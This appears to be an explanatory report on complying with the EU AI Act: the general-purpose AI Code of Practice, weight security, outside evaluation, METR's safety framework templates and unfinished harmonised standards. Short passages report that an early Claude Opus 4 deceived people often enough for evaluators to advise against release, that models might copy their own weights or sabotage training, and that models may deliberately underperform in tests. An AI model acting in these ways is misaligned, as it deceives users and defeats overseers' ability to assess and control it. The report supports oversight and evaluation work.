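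Much of the substance of the security requirements survived, although they appear to have been weakened the most. RAND, an American research organisation, has described five levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. The second draft required the third level, SL3, which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Under the final Code, each provider defines which attackers it wants to stop and only has to explain how far its measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's.

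The provider's goal must still cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This is almost the same attacker that RAND uses to define SL3. The measures also reappear in an appendix, including encryption, background checks, a register of every device that stores the weights, and frequent attempts by the company's own testers to break in. A provider may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective. A laboratory that had reached SL3 by July 2025 had therefore done most of the work needed to comply, even though the Code no longer required SL3 by name.

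Two changes reduced the work. Providers can introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A third change added work because, from March 2025, the chairs also treated models as possible insiders that might copy their own weights or sabotage training. The final list therefore includes isolated environments for running models and checks for tampering with training data.

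### The dispute over outside evaluation

Who should test a model before release was among the most contested questions. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, quotes the first draft as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The quoted measure contains no exemption. The Decoder also points out that the Act did not provide for such external audits.

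Providers objected that there were still few qualified evaluators. They also feared that compulsory testing would turn into a requirement for outside approval before a model could be sold, and some considered the testing unnecessary and onerous. The shortage was a serious problem. If only a handful of organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, requiring outside testing could delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety, or encourage providers to hire unqualified evaluators.

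Other stakeholders wanted stricter requirements for outside testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute called independent assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny". The main argument is that a laboratory has a financial interest in finding its model safe. It also chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and writes the report, so an outsider who sees only the report may not notice that a test is missing. The shortage of evaluators does not remove these problems, and without a requirement there would be less demand for new evaluators.

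Providers could cite Recital 114 because it allows internal testing, and their opponents could cite it because it expects external testing where appropriate. The chairs cited it in December 2024 when they chose a compromise. Under the second draft, a provider needed an outside assessor for a risk only if it could not provide "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk to those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The provider made both judgements, so a confident provider could usually avoid outside assessment.

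The third draft made outside assessment the default. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the draft as a whole much weaker than the first, but saw this change as an improvement because providers could less easily exempt themselves. The chairs let providers reuse an earlier model's risk analysis only for models derived directly from it, such as compressed or further trained versions. They explained that a broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole".

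The final Code keeps outside evaluation as the normal case but defines similarity more broadly than the March rule on reusing analysis. A provider can do without outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model may be any model that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one that has since gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider must know enough about that model to make the comparison, which will often rule out a competitor's closed model. The new model then has to pass three tests:

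- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A cheaper version of an existing model may well pass. A flagship model that is much better at finding security flaws than its predecessors will fail the second test for cyber offence, so it needs outside evaluation for that risk. The exemption therefore mainly covers models that are less likely to need outside scrutiny.

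The exemption for a failed search is easier to abuse. One example the Code gives of a sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 business days. If the provider still appoints nobody, it may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A provider could make its own search fail by offering little money or setting an unattractive schedule. A reviewer should therefore ask when the call opened, what it offered and why each applicant was unsuitable.

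Providers largely got what they wanted on pre-approval. Under the final text, outside evaluators can't veto a model's release, and the AI Office doesn't need to approve it beforehand. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the release date, but a provider acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report first. The provider must explain in the report whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead.

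Some laboratories were already using outside evaluators by then. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because of how often it deceived people. Anthropic released a later version. The final Code would also have left the release decision to Anthropic, but would have required it to explain to the AI Office what role Apollo's advice played.

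Outside evaluation also affects the release schedule. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If a laboratory first runs a public call for evaluators of the same length, it needs at least eight weeks, plus time to negotiate a contract and fix whatever the evaluators find. A laboratory that already has an agreement with evaluators can save about half of that time.

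Outside testing after release caused much less argument, and few respondents objected to it in the first round. The second draft's indicators would have let outside assessors publish their findings after 60 days' notice. Under the final Code, a provider may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The provider must also give suitable evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

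### A laboratory that started in January 2025

Suppose a laboratory expects to release a model with systemic risk in September 2025. In January it plans 10,000 hours of work based on the second draft, the newest available. The hours below are invented, but the results follow from comparing the second draft with the final Code.

| Work begun in January | Hours | Result in July |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation tools and test runs | 3,000 | Kept |
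| Statistical checks and reporting of uncertainty | 1,000 | Kept |
| Repeat tests by a second team | 1,000 | Kept, without the 50% target |
| Automatic re-running of tests every six months | 600 | Kept, with a different purpose |
| Security measures for the weights | 2,000 | Kept, with a few additions |
| Tests for large-scale discrimination | 700 | Reworked |
| Contracts with outside assessors | 500 | Reworked |
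| File showing that the model adds no risk to those on the market | 300 | Reworked |
| Time tracking and a dashboard for the indicators | 500 | Lost |
| Packaging evaluations to make them portable | 300 | Lost |
| Programme to reach the targets for sharing | 100 | Lost |

The laboratory keeps 7,600 hours of work, reworks 1,500 and loses 900. If half of the reworked hours are still usable, about 84% of the work carries over. This is close to the 85% assumed for the adversarial testing pipeline in the earlier cost comparison, so that figure seems reasonable for a laboratory that puts most of its effort into actual testing.

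A second laboratory, starting from the same draft in the same month, might have treated the indicators as its main task. If it had spent 3,000 hours on dashboards, portability and sharing targets, 1,500 on the items that needed rework and 5,500 on the rest, only about 63% of that work would have carried over.

The automatic re-runs show the danger of reacting too quickly to a deletion. The second draft set a target of repeating all evaluations for the highest tier every six months. The chairs removed the fixed cycle in March to avoid unnecessary work, and a laboratory might then have dismantled its re-run system. The final Code brought back a related duty for providers to update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the update if, for example, the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, and they need not repeat parts of the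 assessment that are still appropriate. A laboratory that had only paused its re-run system could switch it on again.

The discrimination tests still produce valid measurements, but the laboratory now has to decide whether the results point to a systemic risk and record its reasons. The contracts with outside assessors need to cover more risks and wider access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Of the reworked items, the file comparing the model with others on the market needs the most work. If it relies on a competitor's closed model being just as dangerous, the laboratory probably can't use that argument any more. The laboratory has to find a reference model it knows well and apply the three tests.

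An item that is no longer required for compliance can still be useful. Portable evaluations are easier to hand to an outside evaluator, and the final Code still encourages providers to share methods. The hour-tracking dashboard is useful only if the laboratory wants the figures for its own budget.

The final Code also creates tasks that the second draft did not describe, such as selecting the five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the laboratory saved every input and output in January, it can do this with a short script, but if it saved only the scores, it has to rerun the tests, possibly on a model that has since changed. Storing the full record costs little compared with running the tests, so it is worth doing even when no draft requires it.

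The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing safety and security practices. This helps explain why so much of the first laboratory's work carried over, since it was building what experienced developers already used. A new developer with no testing programme would therefore have had much more to do in 2025 than an established one.

The September release falls under the new duties immediately. A release in July would have given the laboratory until 2027 to comply, but its users would have faced the same risks.

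The work can also go out of date without any change to the text. The final Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A test that met this standard in 2025 may be useless a year later because every new model scores nearly full marks. The laboratory should build its elicitation tools, statistical checks and records so that it can replace the test questions without rebuilding the rest. It should also record why it considered each test state of the art at the time, because the Code requires it to keep such justifications for the AI Office.

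## Writing a safety framework that can be revised when the text changes

The laboratory that prepared its evaluations from drafts of the Code also had to put its plans in writing, because providers that sign the Code adopt a Safety and Security Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the final text, lists the required contents. The provider describes in general terms how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It also explains when it will run extra tests during development, how much risk it accepts and why, which safeguards more capable models will need, when it expects to build such models, and who is responsible for each part of the work.

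A provider must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A provider releasing a model on 1 September 2025 therefore had less than six weeks to do so after the final Code appeared, so it made sense to start from a draft of the Code. Every later update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the provider changed and why.

### METR's template before and after the final Code

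METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template written as if by an invented developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based the first version, dated 7 April 2025, on the Code's third draft and released a second for the final Code on 13 August. Because the two versions have the same author and purpose, they show the effect of a new text more clearly than two different companies' frameworks would.

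METR also publishes a side-by-side comparison, but it covers the August version and the next one, from November 2025. METR made the November revision to match a new Californian law and to follow the final Code more closely. The comparison therefore doesn't show what changed between the third draft and the final Code, so the table below compares the April and August documents directly.

| Section in April 2025 | Where its subject is in August 2025 | Outcome |
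|---|---|---|
| Known unacceptable risks, how we will detect them, and how we will mitigate them | Risk assessment process; Safety and security mitigations | Split |
| Processes for discovering and assessing risks | Risk assessment process | Merged |
| Standards for model evaluations | Standards for model evaluations | Kept |
| Our forecasting | Risk assessment process | Merged |
| Exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming | No section | Removed |
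| Sharing tools & best practices | No section | Removed |
| Post-market monitoring | Post-market monitoring | Kept |
| Documentation | Safety and security model reports; Transparency; Updating this framework | Split |
| Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Risk responsibility | Renamed |
| Serious incident reporting | Risk responsibility | Merged |
| Non-retaliation protections | Risk responsibility | Merged |
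| Notifications | No section | Removed |
| Public transparency | Transparency | Renamed |
| Improving and updating the Framework | Updating this framework | Renamed |

The count covers the main headings but not the summary. "Removed" means that no section or subsection of the August version covers that subject, even if a sentence on it survives. METR kept two of the fourteen headings, renamed three sections, merged four into larger ones, split two and removed three. Eleven of the fourteen subjects survived, although the number of sections fell to eight. "Notifications" is a borderline case because it was a single sentence about sharing information with authorities, and the August version still includes a promise to send the Framework to the AI Office.

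The rules for serious incidents moved to another section but stayed almost the same, so a count of headings does not show how much the text changed. In both versions, the developer must record nine kinds of information about each incident and must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The main practical difference is that the developer must keep the records for at least five years instead of 36 months.

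The evaluation section kept its heading but gained a long list of information developers should give evaluators, such as whether the model showed signs of deliberately underperforming in tests. METR drew part of this list from its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The list would have been useful whatever the final Code required, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much change the new text caused. METR is also an evaluator itself, so it has an interest in evaluators getting good access.

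The definitions of risk levels became more precise. In April, the level for cyber offence referred to attacks as sophisticated as "nation-state cyber operations". In August, METR defined it as a 50% success rate on offensive tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. According to the changelog, this was because the Code requires measurable levels. A developer that had already tested its model on timed tasks could compare its old results with the new definition, but one that had only asked experts whether the model seemed as good as a state's hackers would have had to start testing.

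### Why a changelog is not enough

METR attributes twelve changes in its August changelog to the difference between the third draft and the final Code. Four are removals, two are reductions, five are additions and one updates the periods for keeping documents. One addition is an exemption that reduces the work. Three of the four removals are misleading if a company reads them as things to stop doing.

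"Removed adequacy assessments" refers to two kinds of review in the April version, under which the developer would have assessed each model during development and its whole Framework every twelve months. The later text removed only the assessment of each model. It kept the yearly review, renamed it "framework assessment", and added a check on whether the developer has followed its own Framework.

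The changelog entry "Removed red-teaming" refers to a section on open-ended attacks on the model to find unknown failures. The August summary still includes a promise of "open-ended testing", although METR had deleted that section. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists red-teaming among the ways to carry out the evaluations that the final Code requires. A company that disbanded its red team because of the changelog would have lost a method it still needed.

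The third misleading entry is "Removed requirement to pre-define risk acceptance criteria". METR's April template listed four conditions for accepting a risk, including evidence that the safeguards work, and the August version omits them. But Measure 1.1 of the final Code still requires providers to describe and justify their acceptance criteria. A company that copied the August template should add its own explicit criteria.

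METR warned that its template might not fully follow the Code. In November it removed two examples of how to judge overall risk because they "appeared noncompliant", so even a specialist working from a final text needed a second revision. A template can save a company much of the drafting, but the company still has to check each passage against the Code.

### Does industry precedent predict what survives?

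Regulators may be more likely to keep a requirement that companies already meet. If so, a developer reading a draft could use existing company policies to decide what to build first. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the evidence needed to test this in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. For each measure under the sixteen safety commitments in the code's third draft, they looked for relevant passages in public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards (developers' reports on individual models).

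The study found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It states that these findings do not indicate legal compliance, and it takes no position on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain. A relevant passage does not show that a company does as much as the measure requires, which helps explain why CSET could conclude in the same month that the final Code goes "far beyond current industry practices". Many companies had written about deciding which risks are acceptable, for example, but according to CSET almost none had defined the threshold.

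METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) shows which subjects have strong or weak precedent. All twelve company policies it covers include safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

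These figures don't match the changes to the Code very well. Securing model weights has strong precedent, yet the chairs replaced the fixed security level with a goal that each provider sets. Elicitation has the weakest precedent of METR's nine elements, yet its requirements hardly changed. Two of the twelve policies name manipulation as a risk and two name illegal discrimination, but the final Code requires every provider to assess manipulation and no longer requires the same for discrimination.

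The evidence can't show whether measures with precedent survived more often. METR made its counts after the Code was final, and some companies may have changed their policies to match it. For example, Google DeepMind is one of the two companies whose policies name manipulation, but METR used the September 2025 version of its policy. The company policies and the drafts may also have had a common source. Many developers had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. METR (2025) had studied three of them in August 2024 and found nine more by March 2025, while the chairs were writing the Code. A proper test would be to count the companies that already had each practice before the third draft appeared, and then ask someone who hasn't seen the counts to judge what happened to each measure.

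Precedent is still useful for planning. If five competitors already do something the law doesn't require, they probably have another reason for it, so the work is less likely to be wasted if the clause requiring it is dropped from the draft.

### A procedure for revising the framework

The developer should start by describing each practice in terms of the harm it addresses, as Google DeepMind does in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. These become "Critical Capability Levels", at which the company considers stronger safeguards. The levels are still a core component of the framework in version 3.1. The company would not need to redefine them if the EU renumbered the Code.

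OpenAI's framework of April 2025 shows that this approach can also fit a later law. One of its thresholds is the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI published the framework three months before the final Code, but METR could still place it alongside Measure 4.1, which requires providers to define risk levels by capability. OpenAI would still have to check the details, since the Code also requires the levels to be measurable and at least one to be a level the model has not reached.

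Some duties, such as sending the Framework to the AI Office within five business days, are administrative and don't address a particular harm. Inventing one for them would only confuse people. The developer should list these duties separately and can usually delete them when the clause that requires them is removed.

The next step is to put the compliance mapping in its own table, with a version number and a date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) is a public example that sets measures from the final Code beside AI companies' safety frameworks, with the date of each framework and, for most, its version. A companion table, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), does the same for release decisions and responsibilities. The dates matter because Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, predates the final Code, so Anthropic could not have written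 it to fit the Code's numbering.

In its November version, METR instead marked the source of each passage within the framework, using different colours for passages from the Code or the AI Act, from Californian law, and from neither. The colours help readers see what the developer could drop without breaking a rule. But when a clause number changes, the developer must edit the framework, issue a new version, explain the change and send it to the AI Office. With a separate table, the developer can correct the number without changing the framework. A small company with twenty practices can keep this table in a spreadsheet.

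METR's footnotes also show why a practice may need more than one entry in the table. They cite both the Code and Californian law for the yearly review of the Framework, so the review would still be compulsory in California if the EU dropped the requirement.

The developer should then record who relies on each draft clause. METR's April template included a commitment that independent assessors would examine new models from 2 November 2025, with some exceptions. If a developer had adopted this commitment, its sales team might have repeated the date in contracts and its evaluation team might have booked assessors for October. METR removed the date in August. Without a list of the people who had used it, the developer would have corrected its Framework and left the old date everywhere else.

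When a new text appears, someone has to compare it with the old one by subject, checking all six parts of each duty. They should then look for requirements in the new text that have no entry in the table. In METR's case, these included a duty to consider overall risk as well as each risk separately. Summaries need checking too. METR's November version includes a promise to publish the framework and model reports in full, but its summary still refers to publishing only summaries of them.

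The last step is to retire practices that no longer have a reason. Before stopping a practice, the developer should ask whether the harm still exists, whether another law or a contract requires the practice, and whether it has helped. If nothing supports keeping it, the developer can stop, archive the evidence, and record the date and reason. If the answer is unclear, pausing is safer. METR's April template included a commitment to publish the full framework and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The August version reduced this to summaries, and the November version restored the commitment to full documents because of Californian law. A company that had only paused its publication process in August could have restarted it in November.

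### One row of the mapping, before and after

The following row is an invented example for a laboratory's incident records. The periods for keeping them come from METR's two templates.

| Field | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Record and investigate serious incidents | The same |
| Harm addressed | A dangerous failure happens again because nobody found its cause | The same |
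| Text and date | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final Code, 10 July 2025 |
| Clause | Commitment II.12 | Commitment 9 |
| Requirement | Report to authorities; keep records for at least 36 months | Report to authorities; keep records for at least five years |
| Evidence | One file per incident; automatic deletion after 36 months | The same files; automatic deletion after five years |
| Who relies on the clause | Incident team, records team, contract lawyers | The same |
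| Other reasons for the practice | Past incidents improve later risk assessments | The same |
| Action | None | Records team changes the deletion date; lawyers check contracts |

The practice, the harm and the people involved stay the same, so the incident team can work as before. The records team has one setting to change. Automatic deletion would not have removed any file before April 2028, so the change isn't urgent, but the team could easily forget it if the deletion rule were not in the table. A real entry should also quote the clause.

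### How revisions go wrong

Clause numbers make bad names for practices because they can change between drafts. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has sixteen safety commitments and the final Code has ten, of which only the first kept its number. Risk analysis is Commitment II.4 in the third draft but Commitment 3 in the final Code, where Commitment 4 covers the decision whether the risks are acceptable. If a laboratory had stored its test results in a folder called "Commitment 4", people using the final Code would look for them in the wrong place.

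Published guides have the same problem. METR's April template referred readers to Appendices 1.1 and 1.2 of the Code for risks to consider, but the final Code describes harmful manipulation in Appendix 1.4. The Oxford study follows the third draft's numbering, and the institute's page for it is dated 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code appeared. The passages Stelling and colleagues collected are still useful, but anyone using them with the final Code has to match them to its measures again.

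Evidence can also be hard to reuse if it is written up in a format that only the draft required. Under METR's April template, a developer would have written an adequacy assessment for each model during development, with six items including the techniques used to build the model, forecasts of its capabilities and plans for analysing its risks. The August version has no such document, but it requires some related information in the Model Report, such as the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. A developer could reuse its evidence more easily if it had stored each fact separately, with its date and source, than if it had to extract the facts from a twenty-page assessment.

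Public promises are harder to withdraw than internal plans. According to CSET, the final Code requires providers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only under limited conditions. A company that had promised full publication because of the third draft could legally have reduced its promise to match. But it would have had to explain why it was becoming less open, and outsiders would have lost a way to check its work. CSET regrets that the Code allows so little public scrutiny.

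Unnecessary promises also create legal risk. In the yearly review, the developer has to list every case in which it failed to follow its own Framework, so each extra promise adds a possible failure to report. California law also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their published frameworks. METR's August template marks the passages that the Framework doesn't need, including the sections on model reports and public transparency. A developer can move these to other documents. It can also wait to publish a promise that only the draft requires until it has decided to keep that promise whatever the final text says.

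The most harmful mistake is to cut safety work because a clause has disappeared. A safeguard can easily become weaker during a revision, as one did in METR's template. The April version required security at RAND's fourth level or higher before a developer built a model that could largely automate AI research, but the August version required only the third level or higher. The final Code did not force this change, since it lets each provider choose a stricter goal, and theft of such a model would be just as dangerous as before. METR may have lowered the level because, as it noted in April, nobody had yet developed the stricter measures, but it wrote in its changelog only that it had edited the safeguards. A laboratory making the same change should write down its reason. If the only reason is that the Code no longer names a level, the laboratory should keep the stricter one as its goal.

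## Working from unfinished technical standards

The laboratory could revise its framework in July 2025 because the Code was final by then. The hiring company is in a worse position because most of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. Until they are ready, the company has to use an existing international standard, work from a European draft or wait.

### From request to citation

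Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission that names the subjects and sets a deadline. For AI, national standards bodies send experts to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, and its working groups write a working draft.

The draft then goes to public enquiry under a number starting with "prEN". For about twelve weeks, anyone can comment through a national standards body. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard, with "EN" before the number.

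At that point the standard has no special legal effect. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so a public authority, the Commission, has to confirm that their text does what the law requires. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, sometimes with restrictions. A provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation. Before then, it has to show with its own evidence that following the standard is enough.

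EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI standard to have completed the process. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the text in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October. European Parliament Research mistakenly gives October, the month of citation, as the month of publication.

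Companies can easily miss this difference. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July and described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" almost three months before it did. The word "harmonised" doesn't show that a standard has been cited either, because the 2012 regulation uses it for any European standard adopted at the Commission's request. A company should look for the citation itself and record its date.

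### The 2023 request and the missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before Parliament had voted on its amendments. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The first eight match requirements that were in the proposal and remain in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, so the committee could have started on all of them without working on a subject that was later dropped.

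The standards were due in April 2025. After that deadline passed, the European Commission replaced its request with a new one, dated 23 June 2025, that referred to the final Act and set a deadline of August 2025. That deadline was never realistic, since the first draft written for the Act reached public enquiry only at the end of October.

Part of the delay came from a late start. DIN, the German standards body, dates the beginning of the risk-management project to 9 April 2024, almost a year after the request. The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office judged in May 2024 that the main one, ISO/IEC 42001, was not fully aligned with the Act.

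The subject was also new, because harmonised standards have mostly dealt with physical safety. Engineers can measure the temperature at which a battery catches fire, but experts have no comparable measurement for how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable. The European Commission (2025) accepted, in reply to questions from a campaign group, that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

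In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a standard due in the last quarter of 2026 may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. This removes a stage at which national bodies could reject a text that had changed after the enquiry, so a company working from such a draft has one less warning before the text becomes final.

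### Where the standards stand

The table takes each draft's status in July 2026 from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Danish Standards runs the committee's secretariat, so it is well placed to know. Later steps come from the Official Journal and from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which gives the dates of the German enquiry.

| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded step |
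|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry ended on 30 July in Denmark and on 11 November in Germany |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Danish enquiry ended on 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Danish enquiry ended on 20 August |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Danish enquiry ended on 16 July |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry over by July; committee processing comments |
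| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September |

On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research still described every standard except the first as in development. Laboratories had even less to work with, because the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

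EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal, which gives a rough idea of when the other standards might be ready. The cybersecurity enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and the risk-management enquiry had the same closing date in Denmark. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite both standards around 21 April 2027, a little over seven months before the high-risk requirements apply to hiring software. If the enquiries on bias and data quality opened in September 2026 as expected, citation would follow between mid-August and mid-September 2027, about three months before the requirements apply.

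A forecast based on one standard is uncertain. Skipping the formal vote could shorten the wait, and a dispute about bias could lengthen it. But none of these dates would give companies the twelve months that Kilian and colleagues found they need. The hiring company would also receive the data standards last, even though they matter most to its product.

### Who can read a draft

Outsiders normally first see a draft at the public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published to widen participation in the committee, notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. A company with an expert on a national committee can follow a clause for a year or two before its competitors see it. Once the enquiry opens, access is cheap. DIN sells the risk-management draft from €173.40, and the Greek standards body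 put the whole quality-management draft online for comment.

In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had done too little to make sure that private bodies wrote such far-reaching standards in an open, inclusive and accountable way. The Ombudsman asked the Commission, among other things, how it would judge the substance of the standards and whether it might replace deficient ones with "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.

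Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

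The request doesn't by itself make any drafts public. The Commission had written in January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them, so its influence is mostly indirect. A small company should still plan on seeing each draft only when the enquiry opens.

### ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 and Article 17

Many companies did not wait for European drafts. In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation directs its work on AI. The standard is for organisations that develop or use AI. Each organisation decides which activities the system covers and can leave out listed controls if it gives reasons. A private certifier can then audit and certify the system.

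The quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires is narrower and stricter. It must ensure compliance with the Act and include the thirteen elements the article lists. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry, turns this list into detailed requirements. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and a note contrasts this with the general quality standard ISO 9001, which also considers customers' expectations.

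prEN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap considerably. According to notes in prEN 18286, its clauses on top management, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex lists how the two documents correspond. The table compares the thirteen items with what a certified company would normally have.

| Item in Article 17(1) | Clause of prEN 18286 | What the company can reuse | What it must add |
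|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance strategy | 4.4 | Little: a list of applicable laws | A plan for meeting each requirement of the Act, including after changes to a system |
| (b) Design | 8.3 | Part: life-cycle processes | Written requirements for each system, covering foreseeable misuse |
| (c) Development and quality control | 8.3, 8.4 | Part: development procedures | Checks of each system against those requirements |
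| (d) Testing and validation | 8.4 | Part: test procedures | Pass limits in the test plan; a set frequency of tests |
| (e) Technical specifications | 4.4.3 | Little: a list of controls | The standard or other means used for each requirement, with evidence where no cited standard covers it |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 | Part: records of data sources and preparation | Procedures for every stage, up to archiving or destruction |
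| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | Part: assessments of effects on people | A continuous process for each system, aimed at health, safety and fundamental rights |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Part: monitoring of running systems | A plan for collecting information from customers' use |
| (i) Serious incidents | 9.5 | Little: internal incident handling | Reports to authorities within the Act's time limits |
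| (j) Communication | 7.3 | Part: a communication plan | Procedures for dealing with authorities and outside assessors |
| (k) Records | 4.5 | Most: document control | The Act's retention periods |
| (l) Resources | 7.1, 7.2 | Most: staffing and training | Measures to secure supplies |
| (m) Accountability | 5.1, 5.3 | Most: management roles | A responsible role for each duty under the Act |

The company can reuse most of its work for three items, part of it for seven and little for three. Another reader might sort some items differently, and a company may do more than its certificate requires. Still, it is fairly clear that work on how the organisation runs carries over best, while the company has to add nearly everything that concerns a particular product or an authority.

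Some additions are small, such as a changed retention period, which a company with good document control can make in an afternoon. Other additions require new engineering work. Clause 8.4, for example, requires test plans to include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result. A company that has always tested its ranking software and then discussed whether the results looked good enough would have to decide in advance what counts as a failure.

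Since October 2026, a company no longer has to choose a route for quality management. It should work from EN 18286 and reuse material from its ISO/IEC 42001 documents where it fits. If it started from the enquiry draft, it should compare that draft with the approved version, beginning with the scope. According to the iTeh Standards entry, the approved version is primarily intended for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service, a sentence missing from the draft's scope.

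ISO/IEC 42001 also has a draft European edition, which iTeh Standards lists as *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Adoption as a European standard would give it an EN number but would not bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### Why a certificate for an organisation does not cover a product

Suppose the hiring company sells two products that rank job applicants, one for warehouse jobs and one for nursing jobs. It manages both under the same certified system, with the same policies, training and reviews. The warehouse product works well, but the nursing product ranks applicants trained abroad too low because its training data contained few of them. The certificate is equally valid for both products, although the nursing product may well breach Article 10.

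An audit of a management system checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, usually by looking at a sample of records. The Act's conformity assessment and its requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight, however, apply to each high-risk system. Good procedures make a sound product more likely, but the provider still has to show that the specific version of the product meets the requirements.

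The same limit applies to EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17. But the standard supplies no test for biased rankings or missing records, so the announcement overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The draft made this limit explicit by requiring a strategy for seven product requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, and referring to other standards for the details.

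The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. A provider relying on EN 18286 should therefore read the decision that cites it, and the annex that links the standard's clauses to the Act, before telling customers what the presumption covers.

### Risk management by three routes

The three routes lead to quite different work, even for a single requirement. Article 9 requires the hiring company to reduce the foreseeable risks to applicants and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the company suspects that its software ranks people lower for gaps in employment, which would particularly affect women who have taken time off to care for children.

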